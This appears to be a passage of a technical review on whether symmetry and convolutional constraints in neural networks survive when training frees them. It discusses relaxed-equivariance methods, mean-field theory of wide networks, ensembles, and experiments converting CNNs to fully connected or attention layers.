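Suppose the teacher has a = 1 and b = 0, so that each neuron reads one of the three inputs. The freed student could end with neuron 1 reading input 2, neuron 2 reading input 3, and neuron 3 reading input 1. Reordering hidden neurons doesn't change the function, but the student's weights would be at a relative distance of about 71% from the original subspace.

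The student became symmetric again without being constrained to, because the labels were exactly symmetric and any network that reproduced them for every input had to be symmetric too. With asymmetric labels, or too few examples to determine the function, unconstrained training could produce an asymmetric network. The experiment was also small enough to run on a laptop, and removing the constraint only sometimes allowed the network to escape.

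### Relaxing a symmetry and restoring it

If a hard constraint can trap training at a poor solution, relaxing it for a while may help. Several methods do this and still produce a symmetric or nearly symmetric network. But these methods force the network back toward symmetry, so their success doesn't show that unconstrained training would have restored it.

Manolache, Chamon and Niepert (2025), in *Learning (Approximately) Equivariant Networks via Constrained Optimization*, add an unconstrained part to each equivariant layer and multiply it by a coefficient γ, which starts at 1. Training can change γ to reduce the loss, but a second number, λ, pushes γ towards zero. λ increases as long as γ stays positive, which strengthens the push. After training, they can set any remaining γ to zero. They prove a limit on how much this changes the output, and the limit is small when the remaining coefficients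 are small.

On a simulation of charged particles, this reduced the squared error of an equivariant network from 0.0056 to 0.0038. A version that kept its unconstrained parts and learned the symmetry from randomly rotated data did equally well. On recordings of a person running, the coefficients kept oscillating around zero instead of settling, which suggests that the data lacked the assumed symmetry, perhaps because gravity makes the vertical direction different from the others. The strictly symmetric network had an error of 0.353 on these recordings, and a method that allowed each layer some asymmetry reduced it to 0.238.

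In *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation*, Pertigkiozoglou, Petrache and colleagues (2026) try to find the right amount of asymmetry automatically. For each layer, a small auxiliary network computes a number from the layer's input and the correct answer. The method subtracts the average of this number over several transformed copies of that input and answer, and a running average of the difference controls the strength of the layer's unconstrained parts. If the data are symmetric, the difference averages to zero, so the unconstrained parts fade out. If the data are asymmetric, the strength can stay above zero, up to a limit that depends on how asymmetric they are.

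Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues tested this on ModelNet40, a collection of three-dimensional shapes in 40 classes. The coefficients on the network's unconstrained parts approached zero when the shapes were randomly rotated, but some layers remained asymmetric when the shapes were in a standard orientation. Even with rotated shapes the coefficients did not reach exactly zero, so the researchers removed every unconstrained part whose coefficient was below 0.01. Accuracy on the rotated shapes was 80%, compared with 68% for the strictly symmetric network.

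*Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (Michaeli, Maron and Soudry, 2026) presents a way to relax the symmetry with less computation. The method adds to the input a signal that does not rotate with the object, so the network can tell orientations apart, and reduces this signal to zero by the end of training. In one small network trained on ModelNet40, this raised accuracy from 67.5% to 79.6% with almost no extra computation. An earlier method with unconstrained layers reached 74.0% and made training more than three times slower.

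Their results for a larger network show what can happen if nobody restores the symmetry. One version also received the orientation of each object as an input and kept using it after training. The researchers then tested all versions on objects with an extra rotation that this input did not include:

| Version | Accuracy, usual test | Accuracy, extra rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric throughout | 83.7% | 83.6% |
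| Relaxed, then restored | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Left asymmetric | 88.0% | 14.8% |

The asymmetric version scored best on the usual test, so a developer who checked only that score would not know that the symmetry was gone.

Restoring the symmetry at the end can also fail if the network depends on the asymmetry. When Michaeli and colleagues kept the added signal at a fixed strength throughout training and then removed it, accuracy collapsed. When training could adjust the strength, removing the signal did little harm, even without a schedule to shrink it. Training had evidently made the network less dependent on the signal, but the network became exactly symmetric only when the signal was removed.

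The accuracy gains are less certain than they appear in the tables. After Michaeli and colleagues tuned the optimiser for the ordinary equivariant network on the particle simulation, its error was 0.0044, compared with 0.0042 for their own method. The much larger gain that Manolache and colleagues reported may therefore be partly due to a poorly tuned baseline.

### How close learned symmetry comes

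Many developers of molecular models now skip the constraint and rely on augmentation, partly for speed. *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* reports that equivariant architectures for three-dimensional rotations can be 10 to 100 times slower. Because the augmented models start from random weights, they don't show whether an existing symmetry survives, but they do show how strongly augmented data push an unconstrained network towards symmetry and how close it gets.

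The paper measures the share of the squared error that comes from broken symmetry, in three kinds of model:

| Task | Share of error from broken symmetry |
|---|---|
| Predicting forces on atoms | under 0.1% in typical models |
| Generating protein structures | 0.04% to about 6%, depending on the noise level |
| Removing noise from images of molecules | 5–10% after 50,000 steps |

In all three, the share fell quickly, to about 2% or less within 1,000 to 10,000 steps. Symmetry was easier to learn than the task. For the force model, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature was about 1,000 times lower for the symmetry part of the loss than for the rest, and gradient descent works better when this ratio is low.

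The share of the error due to asymmetry often rose again later. In the molecular images, it fell from about 80% to 2% and then climbed back to 5–10%, because the rest of the error kept falling while the asymmetry barely improved. With 500 or 5,000 training examples, the force model's asymmetry itself kept growing during training. Fine-tuning datasets are often small, so augmentation may not keep a symmetry in place.

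These percentages also make the asymmetry look smaller than it is, because they are shares of squared error. A share of 0.1% means the asymmetric part of a prediction is typically about 3% as large as the total error, and a share of 10% means about 32%.

Only the last layer of the force model can break the symmetry, because the hidden layers are rotation-invariant by design. The last layer has one list of weights for each of the three spatial directions, and the predicted forces are equivariant only if the three lists are equal. *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* proves that, with the other weights fixed, the loss from broken symmetry lies between two constant multiples of the squared distance from equality. During training, the distance and this loss had a rank correlation of 0.99, so in this model distance in weight space was a good indicator of how far the predictions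 were from equivariance.

The model for molecular images had no such structure. Its output was nearly symmetric, but its hidden layers did not become symmetric in any obvious way. The researchers rotated the model's internal values for a molecule and compared them with its values for the rotated molecule. The two sets were about as similar as the values for two different molecules.

*Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) applies a stricter test to models that predict how atoms interact. Models with built-in rotational symmetry scored above 0.98, and mostly 1.000, while three families of unconstrained models (PET, ORB and AllScaip) scored close to zero. These scores may still be consistent with the small errors in the force model. The built-in models are symmetric down to the computer's rounding error, and a score that uses this as its standard can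 be close to zero even when the error is only a few per cent. A learned symmetry with an error of that size may be good enough for a single prediction, but not for a use that requires exact symmetry.

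## Do very wide networks keep their symmetry better?

Random minibatches push a freed network off its constraint subspace even when the data are symmetric. Maass Martínez and Fontbona prove that this drift disappears in the mean-field limit, where a network with one hidden layer becomes infinitely wide. They describe this as occurring only in large networks. Width helps in some ways, but the limit also requires tiny training steps, which can explain much of the effect.

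### From neurons to a distribution

The mean-field limit starts with a network whose output is the average of what its N neurons contribute:

f(x) = (1/N) Σ φ(x; θᵢ).

Here θᵢ holds all the weights of neuron i, and φ(x; θᵢ) is its contribution for input x, such as aᵢσ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ). The order of the neurons doesn't affect an average, so the function depends only on how often each setting of θ occurs. We can therefore treat the network as N points in the space of possible neurons. As N grows, these points can approach a smooth distribution μ, and the output becomes the average of φ over μ.

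With squared error, this makes the loss a convex function of μ, though it is far from convex in the individual weights. If we mix two distributions half and half, the output is halfway between their two outputs, so the loss of the mixture is at most the average of their two losses.

During training, each neuron moves downhill on

Ψ(θ; μ) = average over the data of ℓ′(f(x), y) φ(x; θ),

where ℓ′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. Ψ measures how quickly the loss would rise if we added more neurons with weights θ. It depends on the other neurons only through μ, so the whole cloud follows one equation,

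∂μ/∂t = ∇·(μ∇Ψ).

The density at a point rises when more neurons flow in than out. *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layers Neural Networks* (2018) proves that SGD in a wide network stays close to this flow.

SGD is random but the flow is deterministic, so the noise must vanish in the limit. In *Mean-Field Analysis for Learning Subspace-Sparse Polynomials with Gaussian Input* (2024), the limit takes the step size to zero as well as the width to infinity. If each step moves a neuron by about 1/N, where N is the number of neurons, then N steps in a consistent direction move it by about 1. Random errors of the same size partly cancel and add up to about √N × 1/N = 1/√N. With 10,000 neurons, that is 1% of the consistent movement.

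### Symmetric neurons and symmetric populations

Maass Martínez and Fontbona distinguish two ways a distribution of neurons can be symmetric. It is strongly invariant if every neuron obeys the constraint, as in an equivariant architecture. It is weakly invariant if transforming all the neurons leaves the distribution the same, even if individual neurons change.

Suppose the symmetry swaps two inputs and each neuron computes tanh(w·x). A network that averages two neurons, with weights w = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), is weakly invariant because the swap turns each neuron into the other. Its output, (tanh x₁ + tanh x₂)/2, stays the same, although each neuron depends on only one input. Projecting both neurons onto the constraint subspace changes their weights to (0.5, 0.5) and makes the network strongly invariant.

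| Input | Neurons at (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Both neurons at (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| (0, 2) | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| (1, 1) | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Both networks are perfectly symmetric, but the projected one can use only the sum of the inputs, so it gives the same output for (2, 0) and (1, 1). The original network's relative distance from the subspace is 71%, which wrongly suggests that it is badly asymmetric.

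Maass Martínez and Fontbona show that any equivariant function these networks can represent has a weakly invariant representation. This follows because feature averaging gives the same function as adding every transformed copy of every neuron, which makes the population weakly invariant. Projecting the neurons usually gives a different function from feature averaging, as in the table, but the two agree when each neuron's contribution is linear in its weights.

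### What free training preserves in the limit

The theorems assume that φ is bounded and smooth, that transforming an input and a neuron together transforms the neuron's contribution in the matching way, and that the loss is convex and stays the same when we transform the prediction and target together. If the data are also symmetric, then in the mean-field limit:

- Free training keeps a weakly invariant distribution weakly invariant. Ordinary Gaussian starting weights satisfy this condition.
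- Free training keeps a strongly invariant distribution strongly invariant, although every weight may change.
- From a weakly invariant start, free training, data augmentation and feature averaging all follow the same path.
- From a strongly invariant start, training under the hard constraint follows that path too.

This follows from comparing the distribution's path with a copy in which every neuron has been transformed. Because the data are symmetric, the transformed path also obeys the flow equation. If the starting distribution is weakly invariant, both paths begin at the same place. The equation has only one solution from each start, so the two paths must be identical. For strong invariance, the same argument applies to each neuron's path.

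With asymmetric data, augmentation and feature averaging still preserve both kinds of invariance, but free training doesn't have to. If the right answers for (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 1 and 0, augmentation and feature averaging learn 0.5 for both, while free training can break the symmetry and learn the right answers.

Strong invariance also depends on the noise added during training. Some versions of SGD add independent noise to every weight, which would immediately push neurons off the subspace. Maass Martínez and Fontbona therefore project this noise onto the subspace. They point out that the theorem also holds with no added noise, so the projection isn't what keeps the neurons there.

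### When symmetric neurons are not enough

Because the loss is convex, replacing a distribution with the average of its transformed versions never raises the loss on symmetric data. Considering only weakly invariant distributions therefore doesn't raise the lowest achievable loss, though considering only strongly invariant ones can raise it substantially.

In Maass Martínez and Fontbona's counterexample, the inputs are points in a disc, the target is the squared distance from the centre, and the symmetries are the four quarter turns. A neuron obeys the constraint only if turning its incoming weights leaves them unchanged. A half turn reverses their signs, so they must all be zero, and every strongly invariant network outputs a constant. If the points are spread evenly over a disc of radius 1, the best constant is 0.5, with a mean squared error of about 0.083. Unconstrained neurons can make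 the error as small as we like.

If free training starts with these weights at zero, they stay at zero by the theorem, but this state is unstable. Suppose a tanh network already outputs the best constant, and we move one neuron's incoming weights slightly away from zero. If that neuron's bias and outgoing weight have opposite signs, gradient flow makes the incoming weights grow at a rate proportional to their current size.

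The counterexample depends on applying the constraint to each neuron separately. A designer could instead group the neurons in fours, with each neuron's incoming weights rotated a quarter turn from the previous neuron's, and require only that a quarter turn of the image moves each neuron into the next one's place. The mean-field theory allows this because each unit in the average can be a group of neurons or even a whole multi-layer network. Maass Martínez and Fontbona prove that if strongly invariant units can approximate every equivariant function, the best strongly invariant solution is as good as the best solution overall. Previous work had shown that this condition holds for some convolutional networks and for networks that process sets.

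### Students with 5 to 5,000 units

To test the theory, they trained "student" networks of 5 to 5,000 units to copy a "teacher" with five units. The symmetry swapped the two coordinates of both the input and the output. Each unit had a 2×2 weight matrix, and the constraint required its two diagonal entries to equal each other and its two off-diagonal entries to equal each other. They repeated each experiment 10 times with minibatches of 20 examples.

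When the teacher was symmetric, students that started on the subspace and trained freely stayed closer to it the more units they had. This was true even when the teacher was only weakly invariant, so that its units lay off the subspace. The wider freely trained students also ended up closer to those trained with augmentation or feature averaging, which stayed on the subspace at almost any width.

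When the teacher had five arbitrary units, which made the labels asymmetric, the free students left the subspace and approximated the teacher better than the symmetric methods did. Having many units did not keep the students symmetric when the data was asymmetric.

Maass Martínez and Fontbona suggest using such escapes to find which constraint fits a dataset. Their procedure starts with all weights at zero and trains freely. If the units leave the current subspace, it adds the average direction of their escape to the subspace and trains again. They have tried it only on one small artificial problem, where it found the right two-dimensional subspace after two additions.

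### How much of this is due to width?

They find it remarkable that a free student stays on the subspace when leaving it could help fit the teacher. For exact gradient flow, however, the result holds at any width. Augmentation doesn't change the average loss on symmetric data, so the theorem that Nordenfors and colleagues proved for augmented training of finite networks also covers free training. *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks* (2019) shows that under gradient flow, a finite network of N neurons already satisfies the mean-field equation, with a distribution consisting of N points.

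Real training differs because it samples the data, and Nordenfors and colleagues left the effect of sampling to later work. For strong invariance, the limit adds that this sampling noise averages out, but it does so because the steps are small and numerous. In the student experiment, the step size was 50/N and the number of steps was 20N. The smallest students took 100 steps of size 10, and the largest took 100,000 steps of size 0.01. The experiment changed the width, step size and number of steps together, so it can't show which of them kept the students on the subspace.

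The two-weight model shows that smaller steps can preserve symmetry better without any added width. When it is trained from (1, 1) on the two mirrored examples with minibatches of one, its weights typically differ by about 30% after 10 steps of size 0.1. After 1,000 steps of size 0.001, which is the same amount of training, they typically differ by about 3%.

*Quantitative Propagation of Chaos for SGD in Wide Neural Networks* (De Bortoli, Durmus and colleagues, 2020) examines the opposite case, in which the network gets wider but the steps do not get smaller. Because the output is an average over N neurons, each neuron's gradient contains a factor of 1/N. At a fixed learning rate, neurons in a wider network therefore take smaller steps, and training takes longer. Raising the learning rate in proportion to N avoids this, but noise then remains even at infinite width. On handwritten digits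 and CIFAR-10, networks in this noisy regime generalised slightly better, so developers have some reason to prefer it.

Width matters for weak invariance. A random set of neurons almost never contains the transformed copies of each member, so the network starts out asymmetric. This asymmetry shrinks roughly as 1/√N as the width N grows, however small the training steps are. In the student experiment, wider networks with random Gaussian starting weights were more symmetric, but never as symmetric as networks that started on the subspace. For a small symmetry group, a developer could avoid the initial asymmetry by starting every neuron together with its transformed copies. Gradient flow on symmetric data would then preserve this arrangement at any width.

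### How wide is wide enough?

Maass Martínez and Fontbona don't say how fast a finite network approaches the limit, and they leave open whether augmentation or feature averaging gets there sooner than free training. De Bortoli and colleagues provide a rate for a continuous model of SGD with fixed outgoing weights. If the learning rate isn't raised with N, the average squared gap between a neuron's path and its path in the limit is at most

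C(1/(NM) + 1/N),

where M is the minibatch size. For a strongly invariant start, the limiting path lies in the subspace, so the bound also restricts how far the neuron can drift from it.

Adding neurons is a poor way to preserve an unstable symmetry, because the constant C depends on how long training lasts. Suppose noise causes a deviation proportional to 1/√N, which then grows as e^(0.5t). To keep the deviation equally small for 10 more units of training time, the network would have to be e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times wider.

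The theory also covers only averages of a very large number of units. Each unit may be a deep network, but a single ordinary deep network doesn't have this form. The theory also assumes bounded activations, which excludes ReLU, though *On the symmetries in the dynamics of wide two-layer neural networks* (2022) had already studied wide ReLU networks whose target has a single symmetry. It is therefore risky to apply these theorems to a large language model just because its layers are wide.

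### Averaging separately trained networks

Another way to average out asymmetries is to train an ensemble of networks separately and average their predictions. Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, prove that with full augmentation an infinite ensemble of infinitely wide networks is exactly equivariant, even though its members are not. This holds throughout training and for every input, including those unlike the training data.

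Their proof uses the lazy regime, where a fixed kernel determines the average prediction. For a plain fully connected network, this kernel gives the same value when we transform both inputs in the same way. Transforming a fully augmented dataset only reorders its examples, so the average prediction must have the same symmetry. They tested finite ensembles on a model of magnetism, pictures of clothing and images of tissue, and found that even ensembles with few members were highly equivariant.

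*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) removes the need for infinite width. Its theorem covers ordinary SGD with randomly transformed examples, under two main conditions. The distribution of starting weights must be symmetric, and transforming any weights the architecture allows must give weights it also allows. A convolutional filter with only one usable corner fails the second condition for quarter turns.

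In the simple case of the two-weight model with minibatches of one, every run is lopsided, but each run is exactly as likely as its mirror image.

When many copies of the same exactly equivariant network are fine-tuned with random augmentation, their average prediction stays equivariant however far the individual copies drift, because their starting distribution is symmetric. The theorem does not guarantee this if the copies all start from the same asymmetric network.

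The average can also hide a complete loss of symmetry in the individual copies. If half of them depended only on x₁ and the other half only on x₂, the ensemble would still treat the two inputs alike, but someone who downloaded a single copy would get a model that ignores one input.

Finite ensembles are an inefficient way to get symmetry. If each copy's outputs for an input and its mirror image differ by 0.1 in a random direction, the averaged outputs of 100 copies typically still differ by 0.01. Feature averaging with a single copy removes the difference completely and needs only two evaluations. Gerken and Kessel point out that ensembles have other uses, such as estimating how uncertain a prediction is.

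### Does a symmetric function need symmetric layers?

In the weakly invariant network with neurons at (1, 0) and (0, 1), swapping the inputs swaps the neurons' values, so the hidden layer is equivariant when the symmetry acts on it by exchanging the neurons. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) proves a much more general result. If a network as a whole is exactly equivariant and its weights are identifiable, each of its layers is equivariant under some action of the group on the hidden values.

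Weights are identifiable if any other weights that give the same function differ from them only by a symmetry of the hidden layers. For tanh, these symmetries are reordering neurons and flipping their signs. The theorem still applies if some neurons are inactive or duplicate others, provided the smaller network without them is identifiable.

For an invariant function, the proof starts by changing the first layer's incoming weights to undo a transformation of the input. The network still computes the same function because the function is invariant. By identifiability, the new weights are therefore a rearrangement of the old ones, possibly with some signs flipped. This rearrangement determines how the hidden layer responds to the transformation. Because it is unique, the rearrangements for different transformations combine consistently and form an action of the group.

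After fine-tuning, an exactly symmetric network may therefore have a different symmetric arrangement from the one its designer chose, as Xie and Smidt's student network did once its constraints were removed.

The theorem also shows that infinite width allows a kind of symmetry that finite networks can't have. No rearrangement of finitely many neurons can match a continuous rotation, because neurons can't change places gradually. For a fully connected tanh network to be exactly invariant to all rotations of a picture's plane, every active neuron in the first layer would need incoming weights that no rotation changes. If the inputs are the two coordinates of a point, those weights must be zero, so the function would be constant. With 100 neurons that are identical except that their weights point in evenly spaced directions, such a network can be exactly invariant to turns of 3.6 degrees, but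 only approximately invariant to the turns in between. *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layers Neural Networks* makes the same point about finite sets of neurons, while a continuous distribution of neurons can be unchanged by every rotation.

Identifiability is known for tanh, sigmoid and some polynomial activations, but it is still an open problem for ReLU. The theorem also requires exact equivariance, which networks trained on augmented data rarely reach. The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with the molecular-image model, whose output was nearly symmetric even though its hidden layers showed no obvious symmetry.

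## What happens when a convolutional network is trained on without its constraints?

A convolutional network has two constraints, which researchers can remove separately. Locality limits each filter to a small patch, and weight sharing applies the same filter at every position. If the training data contain every shifted copy of each image, symmetry can keep the filters equal without weight sharing, apart from the effects of padding. Symmetry can't keep the filters local, because a filter as large as the whole image is just as equivariant to shifts as a small one. Experiments are needed to find out whether filters stay local when trained on real images.

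### Writing a filter as a dense matrix

d'Ascoli and colleagues illustrate their conversion to a fully connected network with a 4×4 image and a 3×3 filter. The filter fits in four places, so the layer has four outputs. A fully connected layer with the same inputs and outputs has a weight for every pixel and every output, which makes a 16×4 matrix. If we call the filter's weights a to i and number the pixels row by row, the matrix begins like this:

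| Pixel | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | b | a | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | c | b | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | c | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | d | 0 | a | 0 |
| 6 | e | d | b | a |

The full matrix has 64 entries: four copies of each of the nine filter weights, and 28 zeros.

In the convolutional network, the gradient for a is the sum of the contributions from all four positions. After the conversion, each copy of a receives only the contribution from its own position, so the copies can take different values. The zeros can change too. The gradient for the zero between pixel 4 and output 1 is the brightness of pixel 4 times the gradient for output 1, so it is usually not zero.

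Converting convolutional layers to dense ones greatly increases the number of weights. A layer that turns a 32×32 colour image into 64 maps of the same size needs 1,728 weights with 3×3 filters, but about 200 million as a dense matrix. Most of these experiments therefore use small networks and small images.

### Freeing a network at different times

d'Ascoli and colleagues trained a convolutional network with three layers of 64 filters each on CIFAR-10, without data augmentation. After 150 epochs (passes through the data), it reached about 72% accuracy on test images. They saved copies of the network at different times during this training, converted each copy to a fully connected network and trained it for another 100 epochs with every weight free. For comparison, they trained an ordinary fully connected network of the same size from random weights. They give its accuracy as about 55% in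 one place and 57.5% in another.

A network converted before any training reached about 62.5% test accuracy, so even untrained filters gave it a better start than ordinary random weights. Networks converted after about 20 epochs did best, slightly outperforming the fully trained convolutional network. Those converted near the end hardly changed. Test accuracy rose during unconstrained training in every case, so removing the constraints never erased what a network had learned.

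The non-local weights, those outside the filters' patches, stayed at or below the 8% of the weight vector's length mentioned earlier. The figure for the ordinary fully connected network is 97% mostly because so many of its weights are non-local. If all weights have the same typical size, a network with 94% non-local weights has a figure of 97%. The earlier the researchers converted a network, the further it moved from the convolutional pattern.

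The filters hardly changed, so weight sharing also survived almost intact. The non-local weights in the first layer came to resemble faint silhouettes of objects, most clearly in a network converted after 13 epochs. These weights seem to compare the whole image with a template, which is a poor way to classify varied photographs but can add to what the filters detect.

d'Ascoli and colleagues also suggest that there is a critical distance from the convolutional pattern. Accuracy stayed high in networks that moved a little and dropped towards the level of an ordinary fully connected network in those that moved furthest. But the networks that moved furthest were also those converted earliest, with the least convolutional training, so the timing could explain the drop as well as the distance.

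Another test gives better evidence that the region near the pattern is good. Averaging the weights of a convolutional network and a freed network in different proportions produced some networks that were more accurate on test images than either original, although they fitted the training data worse.

### Did the filters have a chance to move?

The free training was too limited to show that the pattern is robust. The convolutional network trained with a learning rate of 0.1 and the freed networks with 0.01. With minibatches of 250 images, an epoch takes about 200 steps, so 100 epochs of free training amount to a total training time (steps times step size) of 200, compared with 3,000 for the full convolutional training.

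The filters also change more slowly once they are no longer shared. If 1,000 positions share a filter and contribute equally to its gradient, each separate copy gets only a thousandth of that gradient. Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, prove an exact version of this slowdown for a simple model in which a student network learns to imitate a convolutional teacher. With P positions whose inputs are independent, a student with a separate filter at each position follows the same path as a convolutional student but takes P times as many steps.

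The exact factor doesn't apply to photographs, where different positions are correlated. In one simulation with four correlated positions, the student with separate filters learned faster at the same learning rate. Still, small gradients could be one reason the freed filters hardly changed.

d'Ascoli and colleagues also turned off weight decay, so nothing pulled the old filters towards zero. Adding it would have made little difference at their learning rate. A common strength of 0.0005 would shrink a weight that the data no longer support by about 10% over the free training. At a learning rate of 0.1, it would shrink the weight by 63%. Fine-tuning with larger steps and weight decay could therefore erase much more of the original pattern.

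The lower learning rate also complicates the accuracy comparison. The convolutional network kept its high learning rate throughout, and lowering the rate late in training often improves accuracy by itself, so this may explain some of the freed networks' advantage. But the non-local weights also contributed a lot in the networks converted early. The accuracy results were similar with Adam, and with AlexNet, a larger network, on photographs in 100 classes.

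### Does training remove non-local weights?

Deza, Liao and colleagues (2020) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Hierarchically Compositional Tasks and Deep Convolutional Networks*. In a preliminary experiment, they converted an untrained convolutional network to a fully connected one and gave a small fraction of its zero weights nonzero values at random. This raised the number of nonzero weights in the first layer from 72,900 to 77,005, out of about 8.3 million possible. They then trained the network with SGD to see whether training would remove the added weights. The norm of these weights kept growing instead, and the researchers concluded that fully connected networks don't turn into convolutional ones, even when they start close.

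The two experiments don't conflict. The non-local weights also grew in d'Ascoli and colleagues' experiment, since they started at exactly zero. If the local weights have a combined length of 10, non-local weights that grow fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5, still make up only 5% of the total length. Deza and colleagues report only the length of the added weights, so their result doesn't show how far the network moved from the convolutional pattern.

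The set-ups also differ. Deza and colleagues started from an untrained network, the case in which d'Ascoli and colleagues saw the most movement. They used the same learning rate of 0.01 but added momentum, which carries 90% of each step into the next and makes steady movement up to ten times faster. But they held all the remaining zeros fixed, so more than 99% of the possible first-layer connections could not change. Neither experiment shows where the weights would end up after much longer training.

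Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, trained networks for up to 4,000 epochs, though from random weights. Three versions of a shallow network show how much each constraint contributes to accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Network | After 400 epochs | After 4,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Local, shared filters | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Local, separate filters | 81.5% | 85.9% |
| Fully connected | 72.8% | 78.6% |

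After the longer training, removing weight sharing reduced performance by only 1.2 percentage points, and removing locality as well reduced it by another 7.2. Locality is therefore the more valuable constraint for this task, although symmetric data can't preserve it.

Even after all this training, each neuron in the fully connected network still took input from the whole image, though neighbouring pixels had similar weights. To get local filters, Neyshabur had to change the training method so that each step pushes every weight towards zero by a fixed amount, then sets any weight below a threshold to exactly zero. This produced filters that use scattered pixels within a small area, and accuracy rose to 85.2%, close to that of the network with built-in locality.

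Removing small weights repeatedly can also recover locality. Pellegrini and Biroli (2021), in *Sifting out the features by pruning*, trained a fully connected network on 1.3 million small photographs, deleted the 30% of weights closest to zero, restored the others to their values from early in training and repeated the process. With about 1% of the weights left, many neurons took input only from small patches of the image, and some had learned to detect edges, as neurons in convolutional networks do. When the researchers used only a small fraction of the photographs, the surviving connections looked almost random.

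Plain SGD can sometimes produce localised filters. *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022) reports this for two-layer fully connected networks, and Mori and Weber attribute it to non-Gaussian input statistics. Such statistics aren't sufficient, because Neyshabur's network did not become local even though it was trained on photographs, which have them. A designer therefore can't count on training to restore lost locality without a penalty or a mask.

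### What keeps separate filters alike?

Separate filters can become more alike during training, depending on the data. *Learning in the Machine* (2019) describes networks with small filters that were free to differ between positions. The filters became more similar, though never identical, when the researchers trained the networks on shifted copies of the images. Rotated or noisy copies did not have this effect. With shifted images, the networks reached 99.2% accuracy on handwritten digits and 73.2% on CIFAR-10.

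*Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks* (2021) points out that this approach needs many shifted copies of each image, so training takes a lot of computation. It proposes adding a separate "sleep phase" to training, in which connections between the neurons make their filters more similar. Someone who fine-tunes a network for another purpose has no reason to add such a phase.

Even if identical filters fit the data best, noise pushes them apart. In Mori and Weber's model, the target outputs come from one shared filter plus random errors with variance σ². Once a student with separate filters has learned the task, each filter keeps fluctuating independently around the shared one. For a small learning rate η, this causes an error in a neuron's input whose variance is approximately ησ²/2. Freed filters that start out identical should therefore drift apart by about this much and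 then stop, as long as identical filters still fit the data best.

A shared filter fluctuates too, but it makes related errors at every position where the inputs are correlated, and these errors add up. With four positions, a correlation of 0.5 and the same learning rate, Mori and Weber's formulas give a final error about 2.3 times as large for the shared filter as for separate filters. If each network uses its own best learning rate, separate filters have lower error than shared filters in short training runs but higher error in long ones. So freeing the filters can improve accuracy for a while even when the task has the symmetry.

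Letting filters vary a little across positions can also help, because real images don't look the same everywhere. In *Revisiting Spatial Invariance with Low-Rank Local Connectivity*, Elsayed, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) built layers in which the filter at each position is a mixture of a few shared filters. The mixture starts out the same everywhere, so the layer begins as a convolution, but training can make the mixture differ between positions. Using such a layer as the last of three convolutional layers raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 78.8% to 82.7%. Using fully separate filters in that layer lowered accuracy to 71.9%, because the network overfitted.

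Early layers gained less from this freedom than the last layer did. Some of the gain came from information about position alone, since adding a number that depends on position to the first layer's outputs was enough to reach 80.9%. On ImageNet, Elsayed and colleagues found that an ordinary convolutional network with more filters did as well or better with the same number of weights.

### Attention heads that start as convolutions

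Larger tests use vision transformers, which can represent a convolution without huge dense matrices. A vision transformer divides the image into patches. For each patch, an attention head computes a weighted average of information from all the patches, normally giving more weight to those with relevant content. If the weights depend on position instead, nine heads that each attend to a different patch in the surrounding 3×3 block can reproduce a 3×3 filter.

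d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *ConViT*, let each head choose between the two kinds of attention. The share of attention based on position is

σ(λ) = 1/(1 + e^(−λ)),

where λ is a trainable number called a gate. They started the first 10 of 12 layers with heads arranged like a convolution's and with λ = 1, so about 73% of the attention depended on position. They then trained the model on ImageNet for 300 epochs.

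All ten layers became less local, but they stayed more local than those of DeiT, a similar transformer without the convolutional start. By the end, the heads in layers 6 to 10 made almost no use of position, while some heads in layers 1 to 5 still used it. The starting weights only partly explain why the lower layers stayed local, since DeiT's lower layers also became local and stayed that way. Locality seems to have lasted longest in the layers where training would have produced some of it anyway.

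The starting pattern helped most when data were scarce. In a larger version of the model, removing it lowered accuracy from 82.2% to 81.4% with all the training images, and from 59.7% to 56.9% with a tenth of them.

The gate's starting value also affects how easily a head leaves the convolutional pattern. The gradient for λ is proportional to σ(λ)(1 − σ(λ)), which is about 0.2 at λ = 1 but only 0.00005 at λ = 10. With plain gradient descent, a gate that starts at 10 moves about 4,000 times more slowly than one that starts at 1, and the head can stay convolutional simply because its gate barely changes. The researchers chose a starting value of 1 to avoid this. A designer who wanted the pattern to last could choose a large value, but anyone with the weights could reset the gate.

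ConViT started with random filters. In *Transformed CNNs*, d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2021) used the same method to remove the constraints from trained filters. They took ImageNet-trained convolutional networks with 36 to 164 million weights, replaced the 3×3 filters in the last of five stages with attention layers, and fine-tuned the networks for 50 epochs.

In one of the larger networks, the first converted layer became even more convolutional on average, while most heads in the other three came to rely on content. Accuracy fell during the first five epochs and then recovered. The researchers interpret this to mean that the network had to unlearn something before it could improve.

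This shows that a trained convolutional pattern can break down in 50 epochs, but the researchers set up the training to make that happen. They gave the gates a learning rate of 0.1, a thousand times higher than for the other weights, and chose starting values that put the heads "on the verge of locality". Ordinary fine-tuning might change the pattern much less. Accuracy improved modestly. The smallest network reached 81.0%, compared with 80.4% when fine-tuned the same way without attention layers.

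d'Ascoli and colleagues also varied the time of conversion, as in the experiment on CIFAR-10, but kept the total training at 400 epochs and didn't change the optimiser or learning rate schedule at the conversion:

| Epochs before conversion | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 79.95% |
| 100 | 80.44% |
| 200 | 80.28% |
| 300 | 79.28% |
| 400 (never converted) | 79.04% |

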